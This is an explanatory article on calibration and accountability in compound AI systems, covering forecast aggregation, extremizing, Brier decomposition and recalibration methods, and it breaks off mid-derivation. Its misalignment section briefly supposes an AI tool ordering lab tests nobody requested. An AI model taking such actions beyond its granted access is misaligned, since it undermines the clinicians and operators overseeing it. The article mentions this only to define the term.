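# Calibration and Accountability in Compound AI Systems

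## What is a compound AI system, and what does it mean to call its output calibrated?

A compound AI system is software that combines one or more trained AI models with the code around them. That code writes the prompts, fetches data, runs tools, combines several answers into one and often adjusts the result before anyone reads it. Chat assistants with web search, coding agents and automated forecasting services all work this way. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, trace the term to a post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research laboratory. They reserve it for systems that join a language model to something outside it, so a model that has only been trained further does not count. When such a system outputs a probability, several parts have shaped it, and they often belong to different companies.

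### One question in a hospital risk tool

Suppose a hospital buys a tool from a software firm to estimate each patient's risk of readmission within 30 days of discharge. When a doctor opens the discharge screen, the tool collects the patient's diagnoses, lab results and past admissions, puts them into a prompt, and sends it five times to a language model that the firm rents from an AI company. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the five answers differ: 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 35%. The tool averages them to 25%. It then extremizes the average, or moves it further from 50%, by doubling the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p). Odds of 1 to 3 become odds of 1 to 9, and the doctor sees only the resulting figure, 10%.

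All five answers were higher than that. If the hospital arranges a follow-up visit for everyone above 20%, this patient would get one under the plain average but not under the displayed figure.

| Part | In the hospital tool | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network, with fixed weights | The model provider (the AI company) |
| Prompt and data retrieval | The wording, and the parts of the record that go in | The integrator (the software firm) |
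| Aggregation rule | The mean of five answers | The integrator |
| Post-hoc transform | Doubling the log-odds of the mean | The integrator |
| Context of use | The patients, the quality of their records, the 20% rule | The hospital |

The prompt, the retrieval code, the aggregation rule and the post-hoc transform all belong to the scaffold, the name for all the software around the model. An aggregation rule turns several answers into one. A post-hoc transform corrects a finished probability and leaves the model alone. If r₁ to r₅ are the raw forecasts, meaning the probabilities as the model gave them, A is the aggregation rule and T the transform, then

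displayed figure = T(A(r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄, r₅))

or, for any system of this kind,

output = F(model, scaffold, context of use).

Chen and colleagues use a similar formula, f(L, C, D), where L stands for the language models, C for the other components and D for the design that connects them. C and D together are roughly the scaffold. The formula has no term for the place where the system runs, which is a serious omission when the output is a probability. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, point out that a tool developed where a disease is common may overstate the risk where it is rarer. The direction of the error is not always easy to guess. In a case they describe, researchers fitted a model for obstructive coronary artery disease to 5,677 patients in Europe and America, 31% of whom had the disease. A later study tried it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, where 44% had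 it. The model overstated the risk there, even though the higher prevalence would lead one to expect the opposite, and its estimates were also too extreme.

The hospital tool is invented, but similar systems exist. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a system that puts a question to five personas of a language model and reports their mean estimate, in this case of how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. In medicine, Epic Systems, a large vendor of hospital record software, has built a model named Curiosity that continues a patient's record event by event, much as a language model continues a sentence. To estimate the risk of death, Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, generated 60 simulated futures per patient and calculated the fraction in which the patient died within the period. The probability comes from combining the runs, since no single run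 contains one. When a simulation stops short, the scaffold extends it a few times and discards it if it is still incomplete. The discarded runs tend to be long or eventful, so this rule could skew an estimate without any change to the model.

Epic controls both the model and the scaffold. Twenty healthcare organisations are working to validate Curiosity, and Epic plans to build it into its record software in March 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Nagarathnam and colleagues write that their results on past records do not by themselves prove that the estimates are calibrated risks for individuals, and they ask for validation in each local setting.

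Predictive tools in general are already common in hospitals. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI, according to ASTP (2025), the technology-policy office of the US health department. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports that 80% of these users had models supplied by their record-software vendor.

A doctor who reads "10%" cannot see how far apart the five answers were or that a number was doubled. The model provider's documents would not help much either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. Even if a provider did publish results, they might describe a different signal from the one the hospital tool uses. A language model has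 internal probabilities for its next words, and it can also write a percentage such as "25%" when a prompt asks for one. The hospital tool uses the written percentage, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that one of these signals can be well calibrated while the other is not.

### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten patients with a displayed risk of 10% should come back. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* writes this as P[Y = 1 | S = r] = r for every r, where S is the estimated risk and Y equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Van Calster and colleagues call this "moderate" calibration. A weaker standard requires only that the average risk match the overall event rate. A stricter one, which they regard as utopian, requires a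 match within every possible combination of patient characteristics. Under all of these definitions, calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so one patient coming back after a 10% forecast doesn't show whether the forecaster is calibrated.

Resolution is a separate property. It measures how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't, regardless of the probabilities assigned. Medical papers usually report a related measure, the AUROC, which is the chance that a random patient who has the event received a higher predicted risk than a random patient who doesn't. Forecasts can separate patients well and still give inaccurate probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British tools for predicting ten-year heart risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, which a study had tested on two million patients. Their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.771 and 0.776,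 but NICE Framingham overstated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

In a small example, the hospital tool gives five patients a 20% risk of coming back, and one of them does. It gives five others an 80% risk, and three of them come back. The 20% forecasts match the rate in their group, but the 80% forecasts are too high, since only 60% of that group comes back. Four of the ten patients come back overall, so the base rate is 40%.

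The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better. Each of the seven "correct" forecasts, four low and three high, adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the total, and the three surprises add 0.8² = 0.64 each. The total is 2.20, so the average over the ten forecasts, which is the score, is 0.22.

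That number mixes calibration with resolution, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate them. Group the forecasts by their stated probability. For group k, let pₖ be that probability, qₖ the actual event rate, and wₖ the group's share of all forecasts; let ȳ be the overall base rate. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the derivation in a few lines. Within a group, a share qₖ of the forecasts costs (pₖ − 1)² each and the rest cost pₖ² each, so the average cost is

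qₖ(pₖ − 1)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ).

The first term on the right is the penalty for a wrong number. The second is the randomness left inside the group. Averaged over all groups, that leftover randomness equals the randomness of the whole set, ȳ(1 − ȳ), minus whatever the grouping has explained, Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)². Hence

Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

or calibration error, minus resolution, plus base uncertainty. (Many papers call the first term "reliability", confusingly, since a reliable forecaster has a low one.) For the ten patients this gives 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22, as before.

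Expected calibration error, or ECE, uses the same groups but takes the plain gap instead of its square:

ECE = Σ wₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

Half of the ten forecasts are off by 20 points and half are exact, so the ECE is 0.10, or 10 percentage points. *Scalable Delphi* reports ECEs between 1.6 and 4.1 points for its panels of five. The next table compares the tool with three other ways of making forecasts for the same ten patients.

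| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool (20% or 80%) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| The tool with 80% restated as 60% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Always 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0% for all who return, 100% for all others | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The third row is the forecaster who always gives the base rate. Four in ten patients come back, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless because it gives the doctor no reason to treat any patient differently from any other. The miscalibrated tool has the better Brier score. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives the general rule that a useful forecast needs more resolution than calibration error, because the constant forecast's score equals the base uncertainty. ECE cannot detect this problem,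 and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that predicting the average every time can push ECE towards zero. The last row has the opposite defect. Its resolution is perfect because the two groups separate completely, but the labels are reversed.

A constant forecast is harder to beat than it looks. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six language models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no search and no background information. On the questions that resolved after mid-2025, always forecasting the share of "yes" outcomes scores 0.216, where lower is better. This baseline has a slight advantage, since nobody knows the share in advance. Four Claude models still beat it, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192, while a small Qwen model did worse, at 0.234. These models are no longer the newest, and they had almost no scaffold. Claude Opus was better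 calibrated but less informative on the later questions, most of which postdate its training data. Its calibration error was 0.023 on questions from before 2025 and 0.012 on the later ones, while its resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034.

Calibration and discrimination can also improve together. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), extra training of an open model cut its ECE from 0.127 to 0.040 and its Brier score from 0.199 to 0.145, and raised its AUROC from 0.70 to 0.80.

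Real tools give many different probabilities, so analysts sort them into bins such as 10–20%, which makes the split inexact. *Foresight Arena* (2026) identifies one remainder, the spread of the forecasts inside each bin. Its proof sketch omits another, the covariance between forecasts and outcomes inside the bin, which need not be zero. Both shrink as the bins get narrower, but narrow bins hold few cases, which makes the event rates noisy. It therefore helps to know how the bins were chosen before trusting small differences in calibration error.

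These scores also don't settle which of two forecasters a hospital should prefer. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* constructs two calibrated forecasters for an event with a 50% base rate. Forecaster A gives 0% to a sixth of the cases, 50% to two thirds and 100% to the last sixth. Forecaster B gives about 21% to one half and 79% to the other. They have the same resolution, 1/12, and the same Brier score. Suppose a doctor acts whenever the risk exceeds a threshold t, gaining 1 − t if the event was coming and losing t if it wasn't. At a threshold of 25%, the average gain per case is 0.292 with A and 0.269 with B. At 50%, it is only 0.083 with A and 0.144 with B, because the risk in A's large middle group no longer exceeds the threshold. The value of the output therefore depends on the context of use, including the threshold the hospital chooses, even though changing the threshold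 doesn't affect calibration.

### Misalignment, and three meanings of "responsible"

The same paper reports an experiment in which miscalibrated output was more useful to learners than calibrated output. The researchers used an image classifier that was 94% accurate at spotting immature white blood cells, which can indicate cancer. They showed 300 novices its output in one of three forms: its original probabilities, which were underconfident; recalibrated probabilities; or labels without probabilities. The novices then judged new cells without the classifier's help. Only those who had seen the underconfident probabilities became better calibrated themselves, with their average calibration error falling from 0.063 to about 0.041. The researchers call this an alignment problem because the probabilities that best described the model were not the ones that best helped the novices learn.

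Misalignment, in its plain sense, is behaviour that departs from what the developers or users intend. It overlaps with miscalibration but is a different fault. A tool that overstates risk because its makers tuned it on sicker patients is miscalibrated, but it is still doing the task it was built for. If a tool that can fetch lab results begins to order tests nobody requested, its behaviour is misaligned even if its percentages are perfectly calibrated. The definition also leaves open whose intentions count when they conflict. For example, an integrator may want few alarms while a doctor may want every doubtful case flagged.

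When something goes wrong, people ask who or what was "responsible", but the word covers questions with different answers. Suppose the average before extremizing was 25% for each of 200 patients with a displayed risk of 10%, and the hospital finds that 50 of them (25%) came back. The cause is then fairly clearly the extremizing, since the displayed risk would have matched the return rate without it. Software firms extremize because averaging tends to pull forecasts towards the middle, but these averages needed no correction.

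Accountability is about who must explain and correct the error. That could well be the hospital's medical director, even if nobody at the hospital knew about the doubling. In practice, hospitals divide this duty. Three-quarters of them told ASTP that more than one entity was accountable for evaluating their predictive AI.

Liability is about who must pay, and law, contracts and insurance decide it. The payer might be the software firm that chose the factor, the hospital that relied on it, or an insurer that had no part in making or using the tool.

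## Does combining calibrated forecasts give a calibrated result?

The software firm in the hospital example doubled the log-odds of its average because averaging tends to pull forecasts towards the middle. When the forecasts being averaged are calibrated, this always happens. In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that a weighted average of two or more distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated whenever at least two of them carry some weight. The proof for two forecasters is short and also shows the direction of the error. The size of the correction is harder to determine because it depends on how much evidence the forecasters share.

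### The proof for two forecasters

Let Y again be the outcome, 1 or 0, and let X₁ and X₂ be two calibrated forecasts of it. Then E[Y | X₁] = X₁ and E[Y | X₂] = X₂, where E is the average over many events and the bar means "given". The combined forecast is Z = wX₁ + (1 − w)X₂, with w between 0 and 1.

Any calibrated forecast X satisfies E[YX] = E[X²], which follows from multiplying both sides of its definition by X and averaging. If Z were calibrated, E[YZ] would therefore equal E[Z²]. The two quantities are

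E[YZ] = wE[X₁²] + (1 − w)E[X₂²]

E[Z²] = w²E[X₁²] + 2w(1 − w)E[X₁X₂] + (1 − w)²E[X₂²]

and subtracting gives

E[YZ] − E[Z²] = w(1 − w)E[(X₁ − X₂)²].

The right-hand side is positive unless the two forecasters always give the same number, so Z cannot be calibrated.

Z does have the right overall average, since X₁ and X₂ both do. The positive difference therefore means that events tend to happen more often than Z when Z is high, and less often when Z is low. In other words, the average is underconfident. The best straight-line correction multiplies its distance from the base rate by

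d = 1 + w(1 − w)E[(X₁ − X₂)²] / Var(Z).

The same algebra applies to several forecasters with equal weights, except that the numerator of the fraction becomes the typical variance among their forecasts for a single event. The more the calibrated forecasters disagree, the larger the correction their average needs.

### Two forecasters who both say 80%

Suppose half of a group of patients will return to hospital, and two forecasters each see the result of a different test. Each test is right 80% of the time, and the two tests' errors are unrelated. A forecaster who sees only one test will be calibrated if they give an 80% chance of return when the test predicts a return and a 20% chance when it doesn't.

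Now suppose both forecasts are 80%. Among 100 patients who will return, both tests indicate a return for 64 (0.8 × 0.8). Among 100 who won't, both wrongly indicate a return for 4. The correct combined probability is therefore 64/68, or 94%, but the average is still 80%. Extremizing helps here, because raising the average's odds of 4 to 1 to the power √3 ≈ 1.73 gives about 11 to 1, or 92%.

If both forecasters read the same test, the second 80% forecast adds no information. The average, 80%, is therefore the correct probability, and extremizing it to 92% makes the combined forecast overconfident by 12 points. The table gives Brier scores over all patients, including those for whom both forecasters give 20% or the two disagree.

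| Rule | Figure when both say 80% | Brier score, separate tests | Brier score, same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecaster alone | 80% | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Average | 80% | 0.131 | 0.160 |
| Average, log-odds × √3 | 92% | 0.118 | 0.174 |
| Average, log-odds × 2 | 94% | 0.118 | 0.180 |

With separate tests, the average is uncalibrated but still scores better than either calibrated forecaster. The theorem therefore implies only that the average needs correcting before anyone reads it as a probability, not that forecasts shouldn't be averaged.

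Two forecasts of 80% for a single patient aren't enough to tell whether the forecasters used separate tests or shared one. A record of past forecasts is enough, because forecasters with separate tests disagree about 32% of patients, while those who share a test never disagree. The formula for d gives 1.47 for separate tests, which raises the average from 80% to 94%, and 1 for a shared test, which leaves the average at 80%.

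### How far should the average move?

The same reasoning extends to partly shared evidence. On the log-odds scale, independent pieces of evidence add up. Let L₀ be the log-odds of the base rate, s the contribution of evidence that every forecaster has, and eᵢ the contribution of evidence that only forecaster i has. Forecaster i then reports

Lᵢ = L₀ + s + eᵢ,

while someone with all the evidence would report L₀ + s + e₁ + … + eₖ. If shared evidence accounts for a fraction λ of the average forecaster's movement away from the base rate, the full-information answer is

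L = L₀ + d(L̄ − L₀), with d = λ + k(1 − λ),

where L̄ is the mean of the k reported log-odds. With entirely shared evidence d is 1, and with entirely separate evidence it is k. For five forecasters, doubling is right if three quarters of the evidence is shared. But λ can change from one question to the next, so a fixed factor will be too strong for some questions and too weak for others.

The formula moves the average away from the base rate, whereas the hospital tool moves it away from 50%. The two agree only when the base rate is 50%. Suppose that 15% of the hospital's patients return within 30 days. An average of 25% is then above the usual risk, and if the five answers rested on partly separate evidence, the formula with a factor of 2 would raise it to 39%. The tool lowers it to 10%.

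In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) looked for the extremizing factor that is safest when nobody knows how the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Someone with all the evidence would have a lower squared error than someone who always forecast the base rate, and they asked what fraction of that improvement a combining rule can guarantee. For five forecasters, picking one at random guarantees 20%, averaging guarantees 34%, and averaging and then extremizing by their factor guarantees 41%. The factor is 1.29 for two forecasters and 1.53 for five, and it approaches √3 as the number of forecasters grows.

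People often quote the √3 without these conditions. Neyman and Roughgarden multiply the average's distance from the base rate by their factor, using the ordinary probability scale. In the example above, √3 would turn 80% into 102%, while their factor for two forecasters gives 89%. Some forecasters multiply log-odds by √3, as in the table, but the guarantee doesn't cover that use.

The guarantee also assumes, roughly, that each extra piece of evidence adds less than the one before. This assumption fails if, for example, two experts each see one random bit and the event happens exactly when the bits differ. Each expert can only forecast 50%, so no formula applied to the two forecasts can recover the answer, even though the two bits together determine it.

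Even under much simpler assumptions, a fixed factor can miss much of the possible improvement. Neyman and Roughgarden consider experts whose signals are either all identical or all independent, when the person combining their forecasts doesn't know which. The best factor is 1 if the signals are identical and k, the number of experts, if they are independent. With five experts, the best compromise is about 1.67, which captures only 56% of the possible improvement in either case.

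Random error also pulls averages too close to the middle. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) distinguishes this effect from the problem of evidence being scattered among forecasters. The probability scale is compressed near 0 and 1, so errors there can be larger towards the middle than towards the end. For example, forecasts of 99%, 95% and 80% are roughly evenly spaced on the log-odds scale, but their average is 91%. Their median is 95%, and averaging their log-odds and converting back to a probability also gives 95%.

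Averaging log-odds therefore works well if the forecasters see the same evidence and their errors are symmetric on that scale. It doesn't help when the evidence is scattered among them, since two forecasts of 80% still give 80%. It can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three events, exactly one of which must happen. Three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging log-odds gives each event 32.5%, while averaging probabilities gives each a third. A hospital tool that forecasts several exclusive outcomes would have to rescale its figures after averaging log-odds.

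An integrator with enough past cases can also estimate the correction from their outcomes. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) do this in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, using forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. They estimate a single parameter, which controls how far the averaged log-odds move. Using only one parameter leaves little room to overfit.

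Ranjan and Gneiting proposed a more flexible curve, the beta-transformed linear pool, and tried it on rain forecasts. It passes the weighted average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, whose two parameters set the shape of the curve. Setting both parameters to 1 leaves the average unchanged. Setting both to 3 turns an average of 80% into 94% and keeps 50% at 50%, which is almost exactly the correction needed for the two separate tests. Both methods assume that future forecasters will share evidence to the same degree as past ones. If the integrator changes the prompt so that every call reads the same data, a correction fitted to forecasts from the old prompt may be much too strong.

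### Averaging overconfident forecasters

The theorem assumes that the individual forecasts are calibrated. If they are overconfident, averaging can correct this by pulling them towards the middle. Hora had already proved a version of the theorem in 2004 for forecasts that spread probability over a continuous quantity such as temperature. In *Combining predictive distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2013) generalised both results and showed that averaging such forecasts tends to produce a wider one, which is why it often works well when the individual forecasts are too narrow.

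A change to the 80% example gives the same effect for yes-or-no events. Two forecasters with separate tests still say 80% or 20%, but each is right only two thirds of the time, so each is overconfident by 13 points. When both say 80%, the correct odds are 2 × 2 = 4 to 1, or 80%, and when they disagree, the correct probability is 50%. Their average is therefore perfectly calibrated. If both read the same test, however, they are still right only two thirds of the time when both say 80%, so their average is as overconfident as each forecast alone.

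The theorem also implies that if the average of differing forecasts is calibrated, the individual forecasts cannot all be calibrated. In the hospital, patients with an average forecast of 25% came back 25% of the time. If the averages matched the return rates at every level, the five differing raw forecasts must have been overconfident on the whole. In that case, averaging had already corrected the overconfidence, and extremizing reintroduced it.

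The calibration of a single model call doesn't determine whether the assembled system is calibrated, so an integrator has to test the combined forecast.

### Why agreement between runs is weak evidence

The five calls in the hospital tool use the same model, prompt and patient record, and the randomness that makes their answers differ has nothing to do with the patient. More calls give a better estimate of the model's typical answer to that prompt, but if the model misreads a lab result every time, adding calls won't correct the mistake.

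A standard formula shows how little repetition can add. If the errors of n runs have correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent runs would. At a correlation of 0.8, five runs are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of runs is worth more than 1.25. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, reach a similar conclusion in their review of fifty years of research. They write that combining is unlikely to improve accuracy when forecasters build their forecasts in similar ways from the same, or highly overlapping, information.

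Agreement can also be an artefact of the model's settings. An integrator who turns down the randomness will get five nearly identical answers without adding any evidence. The spread between runs is a useful measure of how stable the model is on that prompt, but a stable answer can be wrong.

Random variation between runs can still justify a small correction. If every run were calibrated despite its noise, averaging would remove some of the noise and, by the theorem, make the result underconfident. The hospital patient's five answers have a variance of 0.005. Suppose this spread is typical, the averages have a standard deviation of 15 points across patients, and the base rate is 15%. The factor is then 1.22, which raises the patient's figure from 25% to about 27%. Doubling the log-odds would change the figure far more, and would lower it. Compression doesn't justify the doubling either, since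 averaging the log-odds of the five answers gives 24%.

### A vote share is not a probability

Many scaffolds ask the model several times for an answer instead of a percentage. They take the most common answer and treat the share of runs that gave it as confidence. If four out of five runs agree, the system shows 80%. That share estimates how often the model gives the answer, which may be very different from the probability that the answer is right.

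Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions many times. On 80 of them, it gives the right answer in 60% of runs, and its wrong answers vary. On the other 20, it repeats a common misconception, giving the same wrong answer in 90% of runs. The most common answer is then right on all 80 questions where it has 60% of the vote and wrong on all 20 where it has 90%. Since the wrong answers have the higher vote shares, no correction that keeps the order of the scores can fix this.

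*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports milder versions of both errors in panels of AI agents built on several language models. The study tested five question sets under five arrangements: agents answered independently, debated, or exchanged messages along a chain, a tree or a hub with spokes. When independent agents answered school mathematics problems, the vote share was too low because the wrong answers were scattered. When agents in a chain answered questions designed around common misconceptions, the vote share was too high because they had persuaded each other of the same mistake. Communication between agents predicted correlated errors more strongly than a shared underlying model did.

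Across all the tests, the vote share had an expected calibration error of 18 points. The researchers then tried several corrections.

| Source of the confidence figure | ECE (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 18.0 | 0.728 |
| Vote share after Platt scaling | 8.2 | 0.728 |
| Another language model's judgement of the panel | 22.5–23.8 | 0.706–0.717 |
| CAGE-CAL | 5.6 | 0.836 |

Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to past outcomes, more than halved the calibration error. It left the AUROC unchanged because it adjusts the numbers without changing their order. A model acting as judge was less well calibrated than the raw vote share, and giving it a description of how the agents had communicated barely helped.

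Huang and colleagues propose CAGE-CAL, a method that runs the same agents on the same question with and without communication. It represents each run as a network that records who could influence whom and which agents tend to fail together on similar questions. A trained model compares the two networks and estimates the probability that the panel's answer is correct. The model can give less weight to agreement that appears only after the agents communicate. The method also performed well on arrangements left out of its training, with a calibration error of 6.6 points and an AUROC of 0.822.

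The results are good evidence that the origin of an agreement matters as well as its size. However, the method is demanding for an integrator, who needs an extra run without communication and a stock of similar questions with known answers. It also needs a label showing which of the five question sets each question belongs to, which a deployed system would not have for an unfamiliar question.

### Do different models help?

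If runs of one model are too similar, a natural step is to combine different models. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, using ForecastBench, a public collection of forecasts about real events. They formed 16 groups of models that had answered the same questions, identified the strongest model in each group, and combined the weaker ones in pairs, for a total of 1,121 pairs. Their main method, learned linear pooling, multiplies each forecast by a coefficient estimated from past outcomes and adds the results.

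In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model's Brier score. That figure overstates the benefit, because one success among many pairs is enough for a group to count, and the researchers identified the successful pairs using the same test data. Of all the pairs, 28% matched or beat the strongest model with learned pooling, compared with 6% with plain averaging. Matching or beating both members of the pair was a smaller benefit but much more common, occurring in 96% of pairs with learned pooling and 66% with plain averaging.

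Calibration improved more often than accuracy. Under learned linear pooling, 69% of pairs had a calibration error no higher than the strongest model's. Larger pools added little. Eleven groups had a successful combination with two models, 12 with three, and 11 with both four and five. Peng and colleagues cite 2026 work by Aitchison and colleagues, which found that forecasts from leading models can be highly correlated, so a weaker but more independent model may add more to a pool.

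The advantage of learned weights is somewhat surprising, because simple averages often beat sophisticated weights that should be better in theory. Wang and colleagues describe this as a long-standing "forecast combination puzzle". Estimating only two coefficients from several hundred past forecasts may have made the task easier here. The coefficients don't have to sum to 1, so they can also correct a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. Peng and colleagues concluded from a control experiment that recalibrating the models individually could not generally explain the gains.

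There are two reasons for some caution about these results. Some ForecastBench questions have several related parts, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities or only one. The main experiments split these parts at random between training and test data, so the test questions were not entirely new. Learned pooling was also particularly effective on financial questions, where the strongest models had Brier scores between 0.210 and 0.247. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so some of these models were not hard to beat.

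### Can a combination do what no single query can?

Systems that prompt several copies of one model often combine lists, plans or reports instead of probabilities. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) examines when this produces an output that no single prompt could have obtained. Its mathematical framework describes an output by how much of each characteristic it has, including bad ones such as invented facts. The model can produce only certain mixtures of these characteristics, and prompts can specify the goal only in broader terms than the designer has in mind. Each copy produces whichever possible output best satisfies its own prompt.

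Within this framework, a combination can extend the designer's reach in only three ways:

- **Feasibility expansion** produces something outside the model's abilities. Suppose a model cannot list ten real references without inventing at least one. If two copies invent different ones, keeping only the references on both lists removes the inventions.
- **Support expansion** brings together characteristics that appear separately. One copy covers one subtopic, another copy covers a second, and the merged list covers both.
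- **Binding-set contraction** combines outputs that each lie at some limit of the model's abilities into one that lies inside those limits, which a copy that pursues a single goal may never produce.

Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that a combination that uses none of these mechanisms adds nothing, however crude or refined the prompts. Using one of them isn't always enough, so they also derive stricter conditions that determine exactly when a combination adds something. In a small test, they asked GPT-5.4 and two smaller OpenAI models for lists of references with a particular balance of topics, using prompts that could name only broader topics. They constructed a working example of each mechanism.

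Plain averaging cannot achieve feasibility expansion in this framework because the limits are linear, so if two outputs satisfy them, their average does too. More importantly, the results concern which outputs a designer can obtain, which is rarely the obstacle for probabilities. A model can already write any percentage from 0% to 100%, but it is hard to know which one is right.

Different prompts can still improve a probability if they supply different evidence. The hospital tool could give one call the lab results, another the medication history and a third the record of past admissions. The calls would share a model and its weaknesses, but their evidence would be partly separate, so some extremizing away from the base rate could be justified. The software firm would have to estimate how much to extremize from past patients and their outcomes, and estimate it again whenever it changed the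 evidence it gave each call.

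## What can a later correction repair, and what can it hide?

The software firm in the hospital example chose its factor of 2 without looking at any outcomes. It could instead have fitted a correction by comparing the tool's averages with what happened to past patients. The standard methods are temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Each uses past forecasts with known outcomes to fit a function that corrects new forecasts without changing the model.

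Later corrections take little compute and often repair most of the miscalibration, but they can't make a forecaster better at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. A correction that looks perfect in an overall test can also be badly wrong for one group of patients or for a newer model.

### Three ways to fit a correction

Temperature scaling multiplies the log-odds of a forecast p by a single number a:

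corrected log-odds = a × log(p/(1 − p))

As a probability, the corrected forecast is q = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ). The "temperature" is 1/a. A value of a above 1 extremizes, and a value below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%. To choose a, the integrator minimises the log loss on the past cases, which penalises confident mistakes heavily:

log loss = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ)]

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this loss is convex in a, so a simple search finds the best value. They also point out that if every past forecast was on the right side of 50%, a larger a always lowers the loss, and the search pushes all forecasts towards 0% or 100%. A small set of easy cases can produce this result by luck. One safeguard is to forbid values of a above 1, although that also rules out any extremizing.

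Language models have a setting called temperature that applies the same formula to the probabilities of the next word. Changing it in the hospital tool would affect how much the five written percentages vary, but it wouldn't rescale them.

Platt scaling adds an intercept b:

corrected log-odds = a × log(p/(1 − p)) + b

The slope a controls how spread out the forecasts are, and the intercept b raises or lowers all of them. The integrator fits both by minimising the same loss. The intercept matters when forecasts are consistently too high or too low, because temperature scaling cannot move a forecast from one side of 50% to the other. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) notes that logistic regressions, the family that includes Platt scaling, generally cannot leave forecasts unchanged. The version above can, because it uses log-odds and so returns the original forecasts when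 a = 1 and b = 0. A version fitted directly to the percentages has no such setting, so it would distort forecasts that were already right.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher forecast should never receive a lower corrected value. Among all functions f with that property, it picks the one with the smallest squared error, Σ(f(pᵢ) − yᵢ)². The result is a step function. Suppose the tool gave forecasts of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% to 100 past patients each, and 5, 20, 16 and 35 of them came back. The 30% group came back less often than the 20% group, so the method merges the two and gives both 18%, their combined rate. The corrected forecasts are 5%, 18%, 18% and 35%.

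The ten patients from the earlier Brier score example show how the methods differ. One of the five with a 20% forecast came back, as did three of the five with an 80% forecast.

| Method | Fitted values | 20% becomes | 80% becomes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 20% | 80% | 0.22 |
| Temperature scaling | a = 0.61 | 30% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Platt scaling | a = 0.65, b = −0.49 | 20% | 60% | 0.20 |
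| Isotonic regression | Two steps | 20% | 60% | 0.20 |

Only the 80% forecasts were wrong, but temperature scaling has to move both groups towards 50%. This halves the error in the high forecasts but introduces error in the low ones, so the ECE stays at 10 points. All three methods were scored on the patients used to fit them, so their scores are better than they would be in a fair test on other patients.

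A more flexible correction can make calibration worse. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) tested several corrections on image classifiers. For one network that sorted images into 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. Matrix scaling, an extension of Platt scaling with about 10,000 parameters in this case, overfitted and raised the ECE to 25.5%. The networks are old, but an integrator with a few hundred outcomes still faces the risk of overfitting. The corrections also assume, as Guo and colleagues state, that new cases come from the same distribution as the cases used for fitting.

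### Extremizing is Platt scaling without an intercept

Many forecasting systems average the log-odds of several forecasts and multiply the result by a factor d. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on one such system, shows that this is a form of Platt scaling. Write each forecast as odds, oᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and let G be their geometric mean:

G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

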